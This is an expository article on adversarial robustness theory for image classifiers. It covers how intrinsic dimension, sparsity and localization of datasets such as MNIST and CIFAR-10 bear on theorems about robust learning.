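# Intrinsic dimension and sparsity of image datasets as tests of robust learning theory

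## Adversarial examples, the cost of robust learning, and two kinds of structure in images

Intrinsic dimension and sparsity measure how much simpler a set of images is than its pixel count suggests. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. Sparsity describes how few basic patterns are needed to compose each image. Robust learning aims to produce classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) that stay correct when someone slightly alters an input to make them fail. According to several theorems, robust learning is not much harder than ordinary learning when the data have low intrinsic dimension or are sparse. Most robustness experiments use a handful of image datasets, so the theorems apply to those experiments only if the datasets have this structure.

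### Images as points, and small changes to them

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 784 axes, one for each pixel. Colour images have three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The total number of values in an image is the ambient dimension, d.

| Dataset | Content | Ambient dimension d | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
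| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 784 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 3,072 | 50,000 |
| SVHN | house-number digits in street photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | over 600,000 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 150,528 at 224 by 224 pixels | about 1.28 million |

A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to move it into the wrong region. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) stressed that these changes are worst-case and that networks often misclassify the altered image with high confidence. Random noise rarely has the same effect unless it is much larger.

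Two norms are standard for measuring the size of a perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size an attacker may use in the chosen norm. For pixel values from 0 to 1, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equivalent, because changes that are each hard to see can add up to a large ℓ2 norm across many pixel values. For example, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

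Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within a budget ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that the prediction for the original image is correct and no point within distance ε has a different prediction. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. For larger ε, computing it exactly on a big network is too slow in practice, because checking every point in the neighbourhood is NP-complete for common architectures. Researchers instead estimate a lower bound from the share of images that are correctly classified and mathematically certified as stable, and an upper bound from the share still classified correctly under a strong attack.

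The usual attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best entry reaches 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when evaluators adapted an attack to its design. These estimates err by overstating robustness.

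### What robustness costs

Nearly all the high scores come from adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described as two nested problems. The inner problem is to search for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. The outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. The search takes repeated gradient steps, each of which moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the result back inside the budget.

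This takes a lot of computation, and robust networks also give up some ordinary accuracy. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust networks were, on average, about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The theory is mostly concerned with how much data robust learning needs. The robust sample complexity of a problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a given robust accuracy.

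Robust training on CIFAR-10 takes a lot of data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading network on 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. Its robust accuracy of about 74% was still the best that Brau and colleagues could cite in October 2026. Extrapolating from many smaller runs, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a plateau near 90%. Labels that no longer fit the attacked images account for some of the remaining 10%. In a small study with human viewers, roughly 10% of the attacked images had this problem, so a perfect score at 8/255 is probably the wrong target.

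### A distribution on which robust learning needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turned the amount of data needed for robust learning into a theoretical question in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They started from the observation that an adversarially trained network could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even under attack, but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. The network had enough capacity, but its robustness did not carry over to new images.

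To see whether this had to happen, they studied a distribution simple enough for exact calculation. Its two classes, labelled +1 and −1, have mean vectors θ and −θ in d dimensions. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. Each example is its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate, with a standard deviation σ that can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). When σ grows at that rate and d is large, a single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, but all the coordinates together give a lot.

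Ordinary learning needs only one example here. The classifier multiplies that example by its label to get a vector w, then labels a new point x by the sign of the inner product of w and x. The class-mean parts of w and x contribute about d to this inner product. The largest noise term is of order σ²√d, a small fraction of d for the permitted σ, so the sign is right at least 99% of the time.

An attacker who changes each coordinate by ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, can reduce it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w. Since w is mostly noise, each of these values is of order σ, and the drop is of order ε × d × d^(1/4). For a fixed ε and large d, this far exceeds the useful score of d. More data helps because averaging n labelled examples shrinks the noise in w by a factor of √n. The drop falls below d once n exceeds roughly ε²√d, and Schmidt and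 colleagues proved that about this many examples are enough.

They also proved that no method does substantially better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, robust error stays near one half, the same as guessing. After n examples, the best available description of the two classes is a pair of Gaussians, centred on some vector z for class +1 and on −z for class −1. If n is small, every coordinate of z is smaller than ε. The attacker can then stay within the budget while subtracting z from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones, which makes the two classes indistinguishable.

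For a fixed ε, the gap between robust and ordinary learning therefore grows like √d, which is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet. These figures indicate the scale of the effect but don't predict the gap on the actual datasets, because the bound also contains unknown constants and a factor of ε², where ε is measured relative to class means whose coordinates are about 1.

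The same work contains a second distribution on which nonlinear classifiers can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, and linear classifiers still need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any perturbation that changes each coordinate by less than 1, so it can learn robustly from one example too. Two distributions that are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense can therefore require very different numbers of examples for robust learning. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues put a similar thresholding layer in front of an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no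 significant difference.

### Why the worst case does not settle the matter

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This seems at first to contradict the result from eight years earlier.

Their theorem concerns a class of classifiers of finite VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some classifier in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension, V, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, classifiers on a line that label points 1 to the right of some cut-off and 0 elsewhere have V = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Linear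 classifiers in d dimensions have V = d + 1.

If some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a number of examples proportional to (V + log(1/δ))/η is enough to reach robust error η with probability 1 − δ. This is the classical rate for ordinary learning, and it holds for any set of perturbations available to the attacker. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, η² replaces η and the guarantee is relative to the best robust error in the class, so it doesn't help when every classifier in the class has high robust error. Montasser (2026) had independently proved the first case slightly earlier, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The bound before these two papers was exponential in V.

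Both proofs combine classifiers by majority vote. One robustly trained classifier can be correct on every perturbation of its training images and still misclassify some perturbation of most new images. Classifiers trained on different random subsets of the data tend to fail on different perturbations, so a perturbation that fools one rarely fools the majority. Voting reduces the amount of data needed, but not necessarily the computation. Montasser also showed that for some classes the number of classifiers to train must be exponential in V.

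The two results are consistent because one concerns the worst-case distribution and the other concerns a particular distribution. Linear classifiers on data with as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 have a VC dimension of 3,073, so on the least favourable distribution ordinary learning already needs thousands of examples, and robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of that. In the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs roughly √d, both well within the worst-case bound. The gap arises because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on that particular distribution, which a theorem about the worst distribution does not rule out.

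As in the Gaussian model, ordinary learning on images takes far fewer examples than the worst case requires. Networks with tens of millions of weights reach about 95% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 50,000 images, although a VC dimension in the tens of millions would put the worst-case requirement far higher. Whether robust learning also takes relatively few examples depends on what the images are like.

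The gap between robust and ordinary learning also appears when the classes do not overlap. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, considered classes that a flat boundary separates with just enough room for the attacker's budget. For any learning method, there are distributions of this kind on which its robust error after n examples is at least of order d/n, while ordinary error falls like 1/n. If the classes have some extra separation beyond the budget, robust error can also fall like 1/n, with no dependence on d.

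Such models still lack a link to photographs. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how the properties of data affect robustness. They found that most of the formal results rest on simple synthetic distributions, such as Gaussian mixtures, whose assumptions are unrealistic for real datasets.

### Intrinsic dimension and sparsity

Suppose every image in a dataset shows the same handwritten 7, shifted sideways, shifted up or down, and tilted by varying amounts. Each image has 784 pixel values, but three numbers determine all of them. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of independent directions in which the data vary near a typical image, and here it is 3. The images lie on a three-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. The surface is curved, so the average of two shifted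 7s is a faint double image rather than a third 7. At any point on the surface, three independent directions keep the image a shifted or tilted 7, and the other 781 lead away from the surface. An attacker can therefore choose from many off-manifold perturbations, which move an image away from the surface.

Sparsity is a different kind of simplicity. An image is K-sparse in a given set of patterns if it is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of them. For example, take a 28 by 28 image that is uniformly dark on the left and uniformly bright on the right, with one vertical edge between. It may have 784 nonzero pixel values. It can also be described with 28 patterns: one of uniform brightness, and 27 steps, each black up to a certain column and white from there on. Only the uniform pattern and the step at the image's edge then need nonzero coefficients, so the image is 2-sparse in these patterns.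 The set of patterns may be a basis, in which each image has just one description, or a dictionary, which can contain more patterns than a basis and which researchers often learn from data. A real photograph of the same scene would have grain, so no two patterns would reproduce it exactly. If a few large coefficients still approximate it closely, the image is compressible.

Low intrinsic dimension and sparsity do not imply each other. A single frame of television static, shown at varying brightness, forms a dataset of intrinsic dimension 1, but the frame cannot be described by a short list of steps or other simple shapes. Images that each combine 100 patterns out of several thousand are sparse, but can vary in 100 directions around any one image. Unlike intrinsic dimension, sparsity also depends on the choice of patterns.

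In some theorems, the requirements for robustness depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data instead of the ambient dimension. Others obtain robustness from sparsity, and a third group requires each class to occupy a very small part of the volume of pixel space. Experiments are needed to determine whether MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have such structure, in the exact form and to the degree that the theorems require, and whether classifiers trained on these datasets use it to become robust.

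## What the theorems assume about low dimension

Robust networks are usually somewhat less accurate on unperturbed inputs. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, proved that this loss of accuracy disappears for certain low-dimensional data. Their condition involves the scale of the data as well as its dimension.

### Scale and dimension

In this model, each image is generated from a list z of k hidden numbers, called latent variables. They are Gaussian with unit variance, with mean vector μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1. A matrix W with d rows and k columns turns z into d values, and an increasing function φ is applied to each value, so the image is x = φ(Wz). The images lie on a k-dimensional surface in d-dimensional space, and the learner is given x and the label but not z. The slope of φ must stay above some positive constant c, so that φ cannot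 flatten the differences between images.

Javanmard and Mehrabi studied the gap between a classifier's robust error and its ordinary error, which they call the boundary risk. It is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly but some perturbation within the budget changes that label. For the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible ordinary error, the boundary risk tends to zero as d grows, provided that

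ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0.

Here p identifies the norm, and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction in latent space. In the ℓ2 norm the power of d is zero, so σ_min only needs to outgrow ε, but in the ℓ∞ norm it needs to outgrow ε√d, because changing every pixel value by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. The proof also bounds the boundary risk at any finite d, and for an ℓ2 budget the risk is at most about 0.4 × ε/(c × σ_min). The same condition suffices in a second model, in which z has mean zero and the probability of class +1 rises with a weighted sum of the latent variables.

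For example, suppose that φ leaves every value unchanged and that W is s times a matrix with orthonormal columns, so it stretches every latent direction by s. The two classes are equally common, and each class mean is at distance 2 from the decision boundary in latent space. The ordinary error is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −2, which is 2.3%. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 in pixel space moves the latent variables by at most 1/s. At s = 1, an attacker can reduce the distance from 2 to 1, which gives a robust error of 15.9%. At s = 10, the attacker can reduce it only to 1.9, and the robust error is 2.9%.

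The number of latent variables, k, does not affect the errors in this calculation, because only the scale s matters. Dimension matters when another assumption makes s depend on k. Javanmard and Mehrabi give an example where every row of W has length 1, so each pixel value has the same variance whatever k is. If the singular values are also equal, each is √(d/k). With fewer latent variables, more pixels carry information about each one, and an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget has to overcome all of them. A scale of 10 corresponds to 100 pixel values per latent variable, which is about what CIFAR-10 would have if k were 30.

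In this example, extra pixels do not help in the ℓ∞ norm. Substituting σ_min = √(d/k) into the condition cancels d and leaves ε√k → 0. With k = 30, ε would have to be well below 0.18 of a pixel value's standard deviation within its class. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, also fails the condition. In that model, k equals d and σ_min is the noise level, which would have to grow faster than √d but grows no faster than d^(1/4).

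The Bayes-optimal classifier depends on W and φ, which a learner does not know, so Javanmard and Mehrabi also analysed adversarial training of linear classifiers, with φ as the identity. An ℓ2 attacker can lower such a classifier's score for the correct label by ε times the length of its weight vector θ. Any part of θ perpendicular to the data lengthens θ without changing its inner product with any training image, so it can only raise the loss under attack. Adversarial training therefore removes that part, and the boundary risk vanishes under the same condition on σ_min.

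This holds for any number of training examples, although with few examples both errors may be high. On such data, adversarial training therefore needs about as many examples to reach a given robust error as to reach nearly the same ordinary error. However, low dimension does not protect every classifier. A classifier that uses a single pixel value has a boundary risk above a fixed constant for any d and k.

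In simulations with d = 300, the boundary risk of the Bayes-optimal classifier fell towards zero as k decreased from 300 to 1. For a test closer to real images, Javanmard and Mehrabi fitted a mixture of factor analysers to the zeros and sixes in MNIST. This model describes each digit as several Gaussian clouds, each spread mainly along a chosen number of directions. They generated 5,000 new images from the fitted models, for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier exactly, and attacked that classifier with perturbations designed to fool a neural network. With ten clouds per digit, the label of a sample six from the model with 1 direction per cloud changed when the perturbation reached an ℓ2 size of 22.6. For samples from the models with 10 and 100 directions, the label changed at 11 and 7.

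The order agrees with the theorem, but the sizes are too large to be credible. A perturbation of length 14 can turn any MNIST image uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell a zero from a six. The attack was built for a different classifier and almost certainly missed much smaller perturbations that would have worked. Each of the three sizes also comes from a single generated image.

### How large a robust network must be

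A robust classifier can exist and still be too complicated for a network of practical size to represent. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied this problem for ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They assumed that every point of one class is at least 2γ from every point of the other in the ℓ∞ norm, and that the perturbation budget is smaller than γ. Labelling each point by the nearer class is then perfectly robust, so the only difficulty is representing that rule in a network.

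Without further structure, a robust network may need a number of weights exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. The proof places grid points at least 2γ apart on a flat surface, then moves each one very slightly to one side or the other. The surface then separates the two classes, but an attacker can push any point across it. A robust network must assign each point's label to its whole neighbourhood, and the labels can follow any pattern. The grid has exponentially many points, so networks that can produce every pattern must have an exponentially large VC dimension, and hence exponentially many weights.

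A k-dimensional surface has room for far fewer well-separated points than the ambient space. For a broad class of smooth surfaces and a budget of cγ, with c below 1, Li and colleagues proved that a network with roughly (√d / ((1 − c)γ))^k̃ weights is enough, where k̃ is of order k log d. They also proved that, on surfaces meeting a curvature condition, some pairs of classes need at least about (√(k/d) / (2γ))^(k/2) weights. The required number of weights therefore grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension instead of the ambient dimension.

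For real images, the two bounds are too far apart to be useful as forecasts. For CIFAR-10 with k = 30, ignoring the unknown constants, the lower bound exceeds a single weight only if the classes are less than about 0.1 apart in pixel value. If (1 − c)γ is 0.05 and k̃ is only 30, the upper bound is about 10^91 weights. The upper bound also covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, so a network that satisfies it could still fail under perturbations that leave the surface.

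The result concerns the size of the network and doesn't specify a number of training examples. Li and colleagues also proved that about N × d weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit N well-separated training images robustly. A network can therefore be large enough to fit its training images robustly but much too small to be robust on new ones.

### Localized classes

Another group of theorems deals with volume. Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable when classes are spread out in pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the result for the unit cube of pixel values. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to some class. Then, with probability at least

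1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

it either misclassifies a random image of that class or changes its label under some perturbation of ℓ2 length ε. U is the highest probability density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a budget of 1 is enough for over 99% of its images, whatever d is. In CIFAR-10's cube, opposite corners are 55 apart. But a class confined to a region of volume V has a U of at least 1/V, so when V is tiny the bound falls below zero and no longer rules out a robust classifier.

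Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires this kind of confinement. A class is localized at rate a if some region with a volume of at most C × e^(−ad), where C is a constant, contains all but a small share δ of the class's probability. Pal and colleagues call such a class concentrated, but "localized", the term used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, avoids confusion with concentration of measure, the geometric effect behind the impossibility theorems.

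The theorem of Pal and colleagues applies to images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at ℓ2 budget ε, then at least one class is localized at rate ε. If the K classes are equally common, all of them are localized, with Kδ in place of δ. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this second result is informative only if the robust error is below 10%.

In the proof, an image is safe only if the classifier correctly labels every point within ε of it. The safe images of a class therefore lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to that class. In high dimension d, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, and removing a layer of thickness ε leaves at most (1 − ε)^d of the volume, which is less than e^(−εd). For CIFAR-10, the cube of pixel values fits in a ball of radius 27.7, and scaling that ball to radius 1 turns the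 usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 into ε = 0.018. The safe images of a class then occupy at most about 10^−24 of its region's volume.

Localization is a much weaker property than low dimension. A surface with fewer than d dimensions has zero volume, so data on it are localized at every rate. But a class that fills a ball of half the available radius has intrinsic dimension d and is also localized, at rate log 2 (about 0.69).

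Localization is also not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that localization with separation is enough. Suppose each class has a region containing all but a share δ of its probability, and at most a share β of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has robust error of at most δ + β. In the simplest case, this classifier assigns to each class every point within ε of that class's region. This construction uses only the separation between regions. It requires knowing the regions, and in general the theorem provides no algorithm for finding the classifier from examples.

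Pal and colleagues built a classifier for the special case in which each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace. It approximates an image as a weighted sum of a few training images and takes a majority vote of their labels. They proved that the predicted label stays the same throughout a polyhedron around the image, and this polyhedron can extend much further in some directions than in others.

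Pal and colleagues tested the subspace classifier on MNIST, with each image scaled to length 1, against randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of a network's labels over noisy copies of an image. When they attacked the smoothed network with perturbations confined to the polyhedra, its accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at a perturbation size of about 0.4. The subspace classifier could still recover the correct digit. This comparison favours the subspace classifier because its guarantee covers exactly those polyhedra. Pal and colleagues also looked for perturbations that favour smoothing.

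### Trained networks on low-dimensional data

Low-dimensional data can make a network trained in the ordinary way vulnerable to adversarial examples. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, considered data on a k-dimensional linear subspace. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Training adjusts the weights from the pixels to these units and leaves the output weights fixed.

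Each training step changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of training images. These images lie in the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random initial value. This part doesn't affect the output on unperturbed images, but it does once an attacker moves an image off the subspace.

With standard starting weights, the gradient of the output in the d − k perpendicular directions has length at least √(q(d − k)/(2d)), where q is the share of units active on the image. This bound is about 0.5 if half the units are active and k is small compared with d. A smaller k raises the bound because it leaves more perpendicular directions.

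Melamed and colleagues also proved that adversarial examples exist, which a large gradient alone does not guarantee. Moving any image on the subspace far enough along a single perpendicular direction changes its predicted label, and that label determines which way to move. The distance needed is proportional to the network's output for the image. If each pixel value has a typical size of 1, an image has a length of about √d. For the training images nearest the decision boundary, the output grows only like a power of log d before training effectively stops. At large d, a perturbation that is very short relative to the image can therefore change their labels.

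This proof requires d − k to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which limits the network to eight units for CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues attribute the restriction to their proof method and saw the same effect in experiments with deeper networks.

Smaller starting weights make a network harder to fool with perturbations that leave the data's subspace, as does weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on synthetic data from a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Reducing the first layer's starting weights increased the perturbation needed to fool the network, but made almost no difference when the attack had to stay within the subspace.

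Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that this weakness would disappear with enough training, because the trained part of the weights keeps growing until the random part is negligible beside it. They proposed a mechanism that persists through long training. In their model, the images form clusters, each on its own k-dimensional flat patch, and all the images in a cluster share a random offset in pixel space. Training therefore builds the offsets into the weights, and an attacker can change the label by adding or subtracting a combination of the offsets.

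Haldar and colleagues proved upper bounds on the perturbations needed to change the classifications of a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on data whose cluster centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the offsets are as large as their assumptions allow, the off-manifold bound in the ℓ2 norm falls as the gap d − k grows, then levels off. The bound for perturbations along the patches is of the same order, so off-manifold attacks do not clearly need smaller perturbations in this norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the off-manifold bound goes to zero roughly like √(log d / d). Much of this decline occurs because a perturbation of fixed ℓ2 length changes each pixel value less when it is spread over more pixels.

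Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the gap by adding a grey border to MNIST images, which adds pixels but no information. As the border widened, smaller ℓ2 perturbations were enough to fool a convolutional network, though this effect eventually levelled off. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack also fell with padding on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

They then trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Networks trained at higher resolutions were easier to fool, although ordinary accuracy was about 99% and nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension barely changed with resolution. In separate simulations, shrinking the starting weights to a hundredth of their usual size helped only slightly, as did weight decay.

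### When a robust classifier exists but training misses it

The theorems of Javanmard and Mehrabi and of Melamed and colleagues can both be true of the same data, because the first describes the best classifier and the second describes the classifier that ordinary training finds. In the example with s = 10, the best classifier is linear, with an ordinary error of 2.3% and a robust error of 2.9%. Suppose its weight vector gains a component perpendicular to the data and ten times as long as the original vector. The classifier still labels every unperturbed image the same way, so the ordinary error stays at 2.3%. But a perturbation of length 1 can now shift the score about ten times as far, and the robust error rises to 16.0%. For linear classifiers, the condition that Javanmard and Mehrabi derived contains exactly this factor. Adversarial training removes the extra component, but ordinary training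 does not, because the component has no effect on the ordinary loss.

The model of Haldar and colleagues also differs in scale, because it preserves distances when it places the patches in pixel space. σ_min therefore stays at 1 however large d becomes, much as adding a grey border to images leaves the distances between them unchanged. For a fixed budget, the condition of Javanmard and Mehrabi then fails in both norms.

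Higher resolution has a different effect, because it repeats the same signal over more pixels. If this makes σ_min grow like √d, the ratio in the ℓ∞ condition stays constant, and the guarantee for the best classifier is no weaker at 320 pixels than at 64. The ImageNet result therefore probably has more to do with training or network design than with the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly found that image classes become more localized as resolution rises, yet trained networks become easier to attack.

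Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps because the perturbed images fill all d dimensions, leaving no off-manifold directions, though covering so many dimensions takes more examples. Even networks that do well on robustness benchmarks allow far more variation within a class than real images contain. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that the inputs that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks examined assign to a class have an estimated dimension of about 150, compared with about 24 for natural images.

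Checking any of these theorems on a dataset requires more than its intrinsic dimension. The table lists each theorem's requirements and the corresponding measurements.

| Source | Data model | Condition | Conclusion | What to measure on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Mehrabi | φ(Wz) with k Gaussian latent variables | σ_min(W) outgrows ε in ℓ2, or ε√d in ℓ∞ | The classifier with the lowest ordinary error is also robust | Smallest spread of the images along the surface, relative to ε |
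| Li and colleagues | Two classes on a smooth k-dimensional surface | Classes at least 2γ apart in ℓ∞, budget below γ | A network of size exponential in k resists on-manifold perturbations | k, the distance between classes, and the curvature of the surface |
| Pal and colleagues, necessary condition | Any distribution in the unit ball | Some classifier has robust error at most δ | At least one class is localized | Volume of the region holding nearly all of a class |
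| Pal and colleagues, sufficient condition | Any distribution in the unit ball | Class regions more than 2ε apart, except for a small share of images | A robust classifier exists | Distance between the class regions |
| Melamed and colleagues | Flat k-dimensional subspace | Ordinary training from standard starting weights | Large gradients perpendicular to the subspace | Variance outside the best-fitting k-dimensional subspace |
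| Haldar and colleagues | Clusters on k-dimensional patches with random offsets | Ordinary training to convergence | Off-manifold ℓ∞ perturbations can shrink to zero as d − k grows | d − k, and the size of the offsets between clusters |

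## What the theorems assume about sparsity

A K-sparse image combines a small number K of patterns, so it lies in the K-dimensional subspace they span. Different images can use different patterns. A defender who can identify an image's patterns can discard everything outside their span, which removes most of an adversarial perturbation and leaves the image intact. The theorems on sparsity differ in how the defender finds the patterns and in what prevents an attacker from changing them.

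### Keeping only the largest coefficients

As in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, an attacker who can change every pixel value by ε can shift a linear classifier's score by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. If the typical size of a weight does not depend on the number of pixels, the shift grows in proportion to the ambient dimension d.

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter expresses the image in an orthonormal basis, which is a set of d mutually perpendicular patterns of length 1. It keeps the K coefficients with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the image. An exactly K-sparse image passes through unchanged. If the perturbation does not change which K patterns the filter keeps, only the part of the perturbation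 along those patterns reaches the classifier.

Marzi and colleagues calculated the remaining damage by treating the weights as independent random numbers with mean and median zero. Let μ be the average absolute weight. Without the filter, the shift is about εμd. With it, an attacker who knows the weights but not the filter causes a shift of about εμK, which is K/d times the unfiltered shift.

An attacker who also knows the filter can target the part of the weights that passes through it. The remaining damage is at most of order K/d times a power of log d if the patterns are compact, meaning that the ℓ1 norm of each pattern (the sum of its absolute values) grows no faster than log d. A pattern of Euclidean length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if it covers a single pixel and √d if it is spread evenly over the whole image.

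For an MNIST image, d is 784. If K is 24, K/d is 3.1%, so the filter reduces the damage from an uninformed attack about 33-fold. The filter helps less if the attacker knows it. If the weights are Gaussian and each kept pattern covers its own block of 4 by 4 pixels with values of ±1/4, each pattern has an ℓ1 norm of 4, and the remaining damage is 4 × 24/784, or about 12%. If each pattern instead spreads evenly over the whole image, the remaining damage is √(24/784), or about 17%, which is the worst average result that any orthonormal basis can give for Gaussian weights. Knowing the filter makes the attack four to six times as damaging in this example, but the filter still removes most of the damage.

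These figures are averages over random classifiers, and training does not produce random weights. If a classifier's weights were a weighted sum of only the patterns the filter keeps, the filter would remove nothing useful to the attacker. Trained weights probably lie between these extremes, because they must respond to patterns that occur in the images. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, 2025) derives an ℓ∞ guarantee for linear classifiers acting on a sparse set of learned features. The sum of absolute weights also determines that guarantee.

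### Whether an attacker can change the selection

The argument fails if the perturbation makes the filter keep the wrong patterns. Changing each pixel value by at most ε changes a coefficient by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its pattern. Let M be the largest ℓ1 norm in the basis. For an exactly K-sparse image, the selection is safe if the smallest nonzero coefficient is larger than 2Mε in magnitude, because the perturbation can shrink that coefficient by up to Mε and raise a zero coefficient to as much as Mε.

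For edges, this condition sets a minimum difference in brightness. An edge pattern is positive on one half and equally negative on the other, and its coefficient is half its ℓ1 norm times the difference in brightness between the two halves. If all patterns have the same ℓ1 norm, every edge in the sparse description must have a brightness difference of more than 4ε. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, this is about an eighth of the range from black to white. At ε = 0.25, it is the whole range, so no edge can meet the condition.

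The condition is stricter for compressible images, because their coefficients outside the top K are nonzero even before an attack. The gap between the Kth and the next largest coefficient must exceed 2Mε. Suppose each coefficient equals 10 divided by its rank (10, 5, 3.33 and so on), with M = 4 and ε = 8/255. The required gap is 0.25. If the image had exactly 24 nonzero coefficients, the smallest would be 0.42 and the selection would be safe. If the sequence continues, the 25th coefficient is 0.40, and the gap of 0.017 is about fifteen times too small. An attacker can then change which of the weaker patterns are selected, although this does not necessarily change the label.

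### Experiments with the filter

Marzi and colleagues tested the filter on a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens in MNIST. They used wavelets, which are short oscillating patterns at many positions and several sizes. When the filter kept 2% of the coefficients, accuracy was 98.59% without an attack, 97.31% when the attacker did not know the filter and 94.62% when the attacker knew it. The same attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.20% to 0%. For other pairs of digits, the best share of coefficients to keep was between 1% and 5%.

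The short paper *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* and the longer *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (both Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) extend the group's method to convolutional networks. A network of ReLU units is linear around an image until a perturbation switches some unit on or off, so the argument for linear classifiers holds approximately for small perturbations. The table gives perturbation budgets for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the lowest accuracy under any ℓ∞ attack tried in each test.

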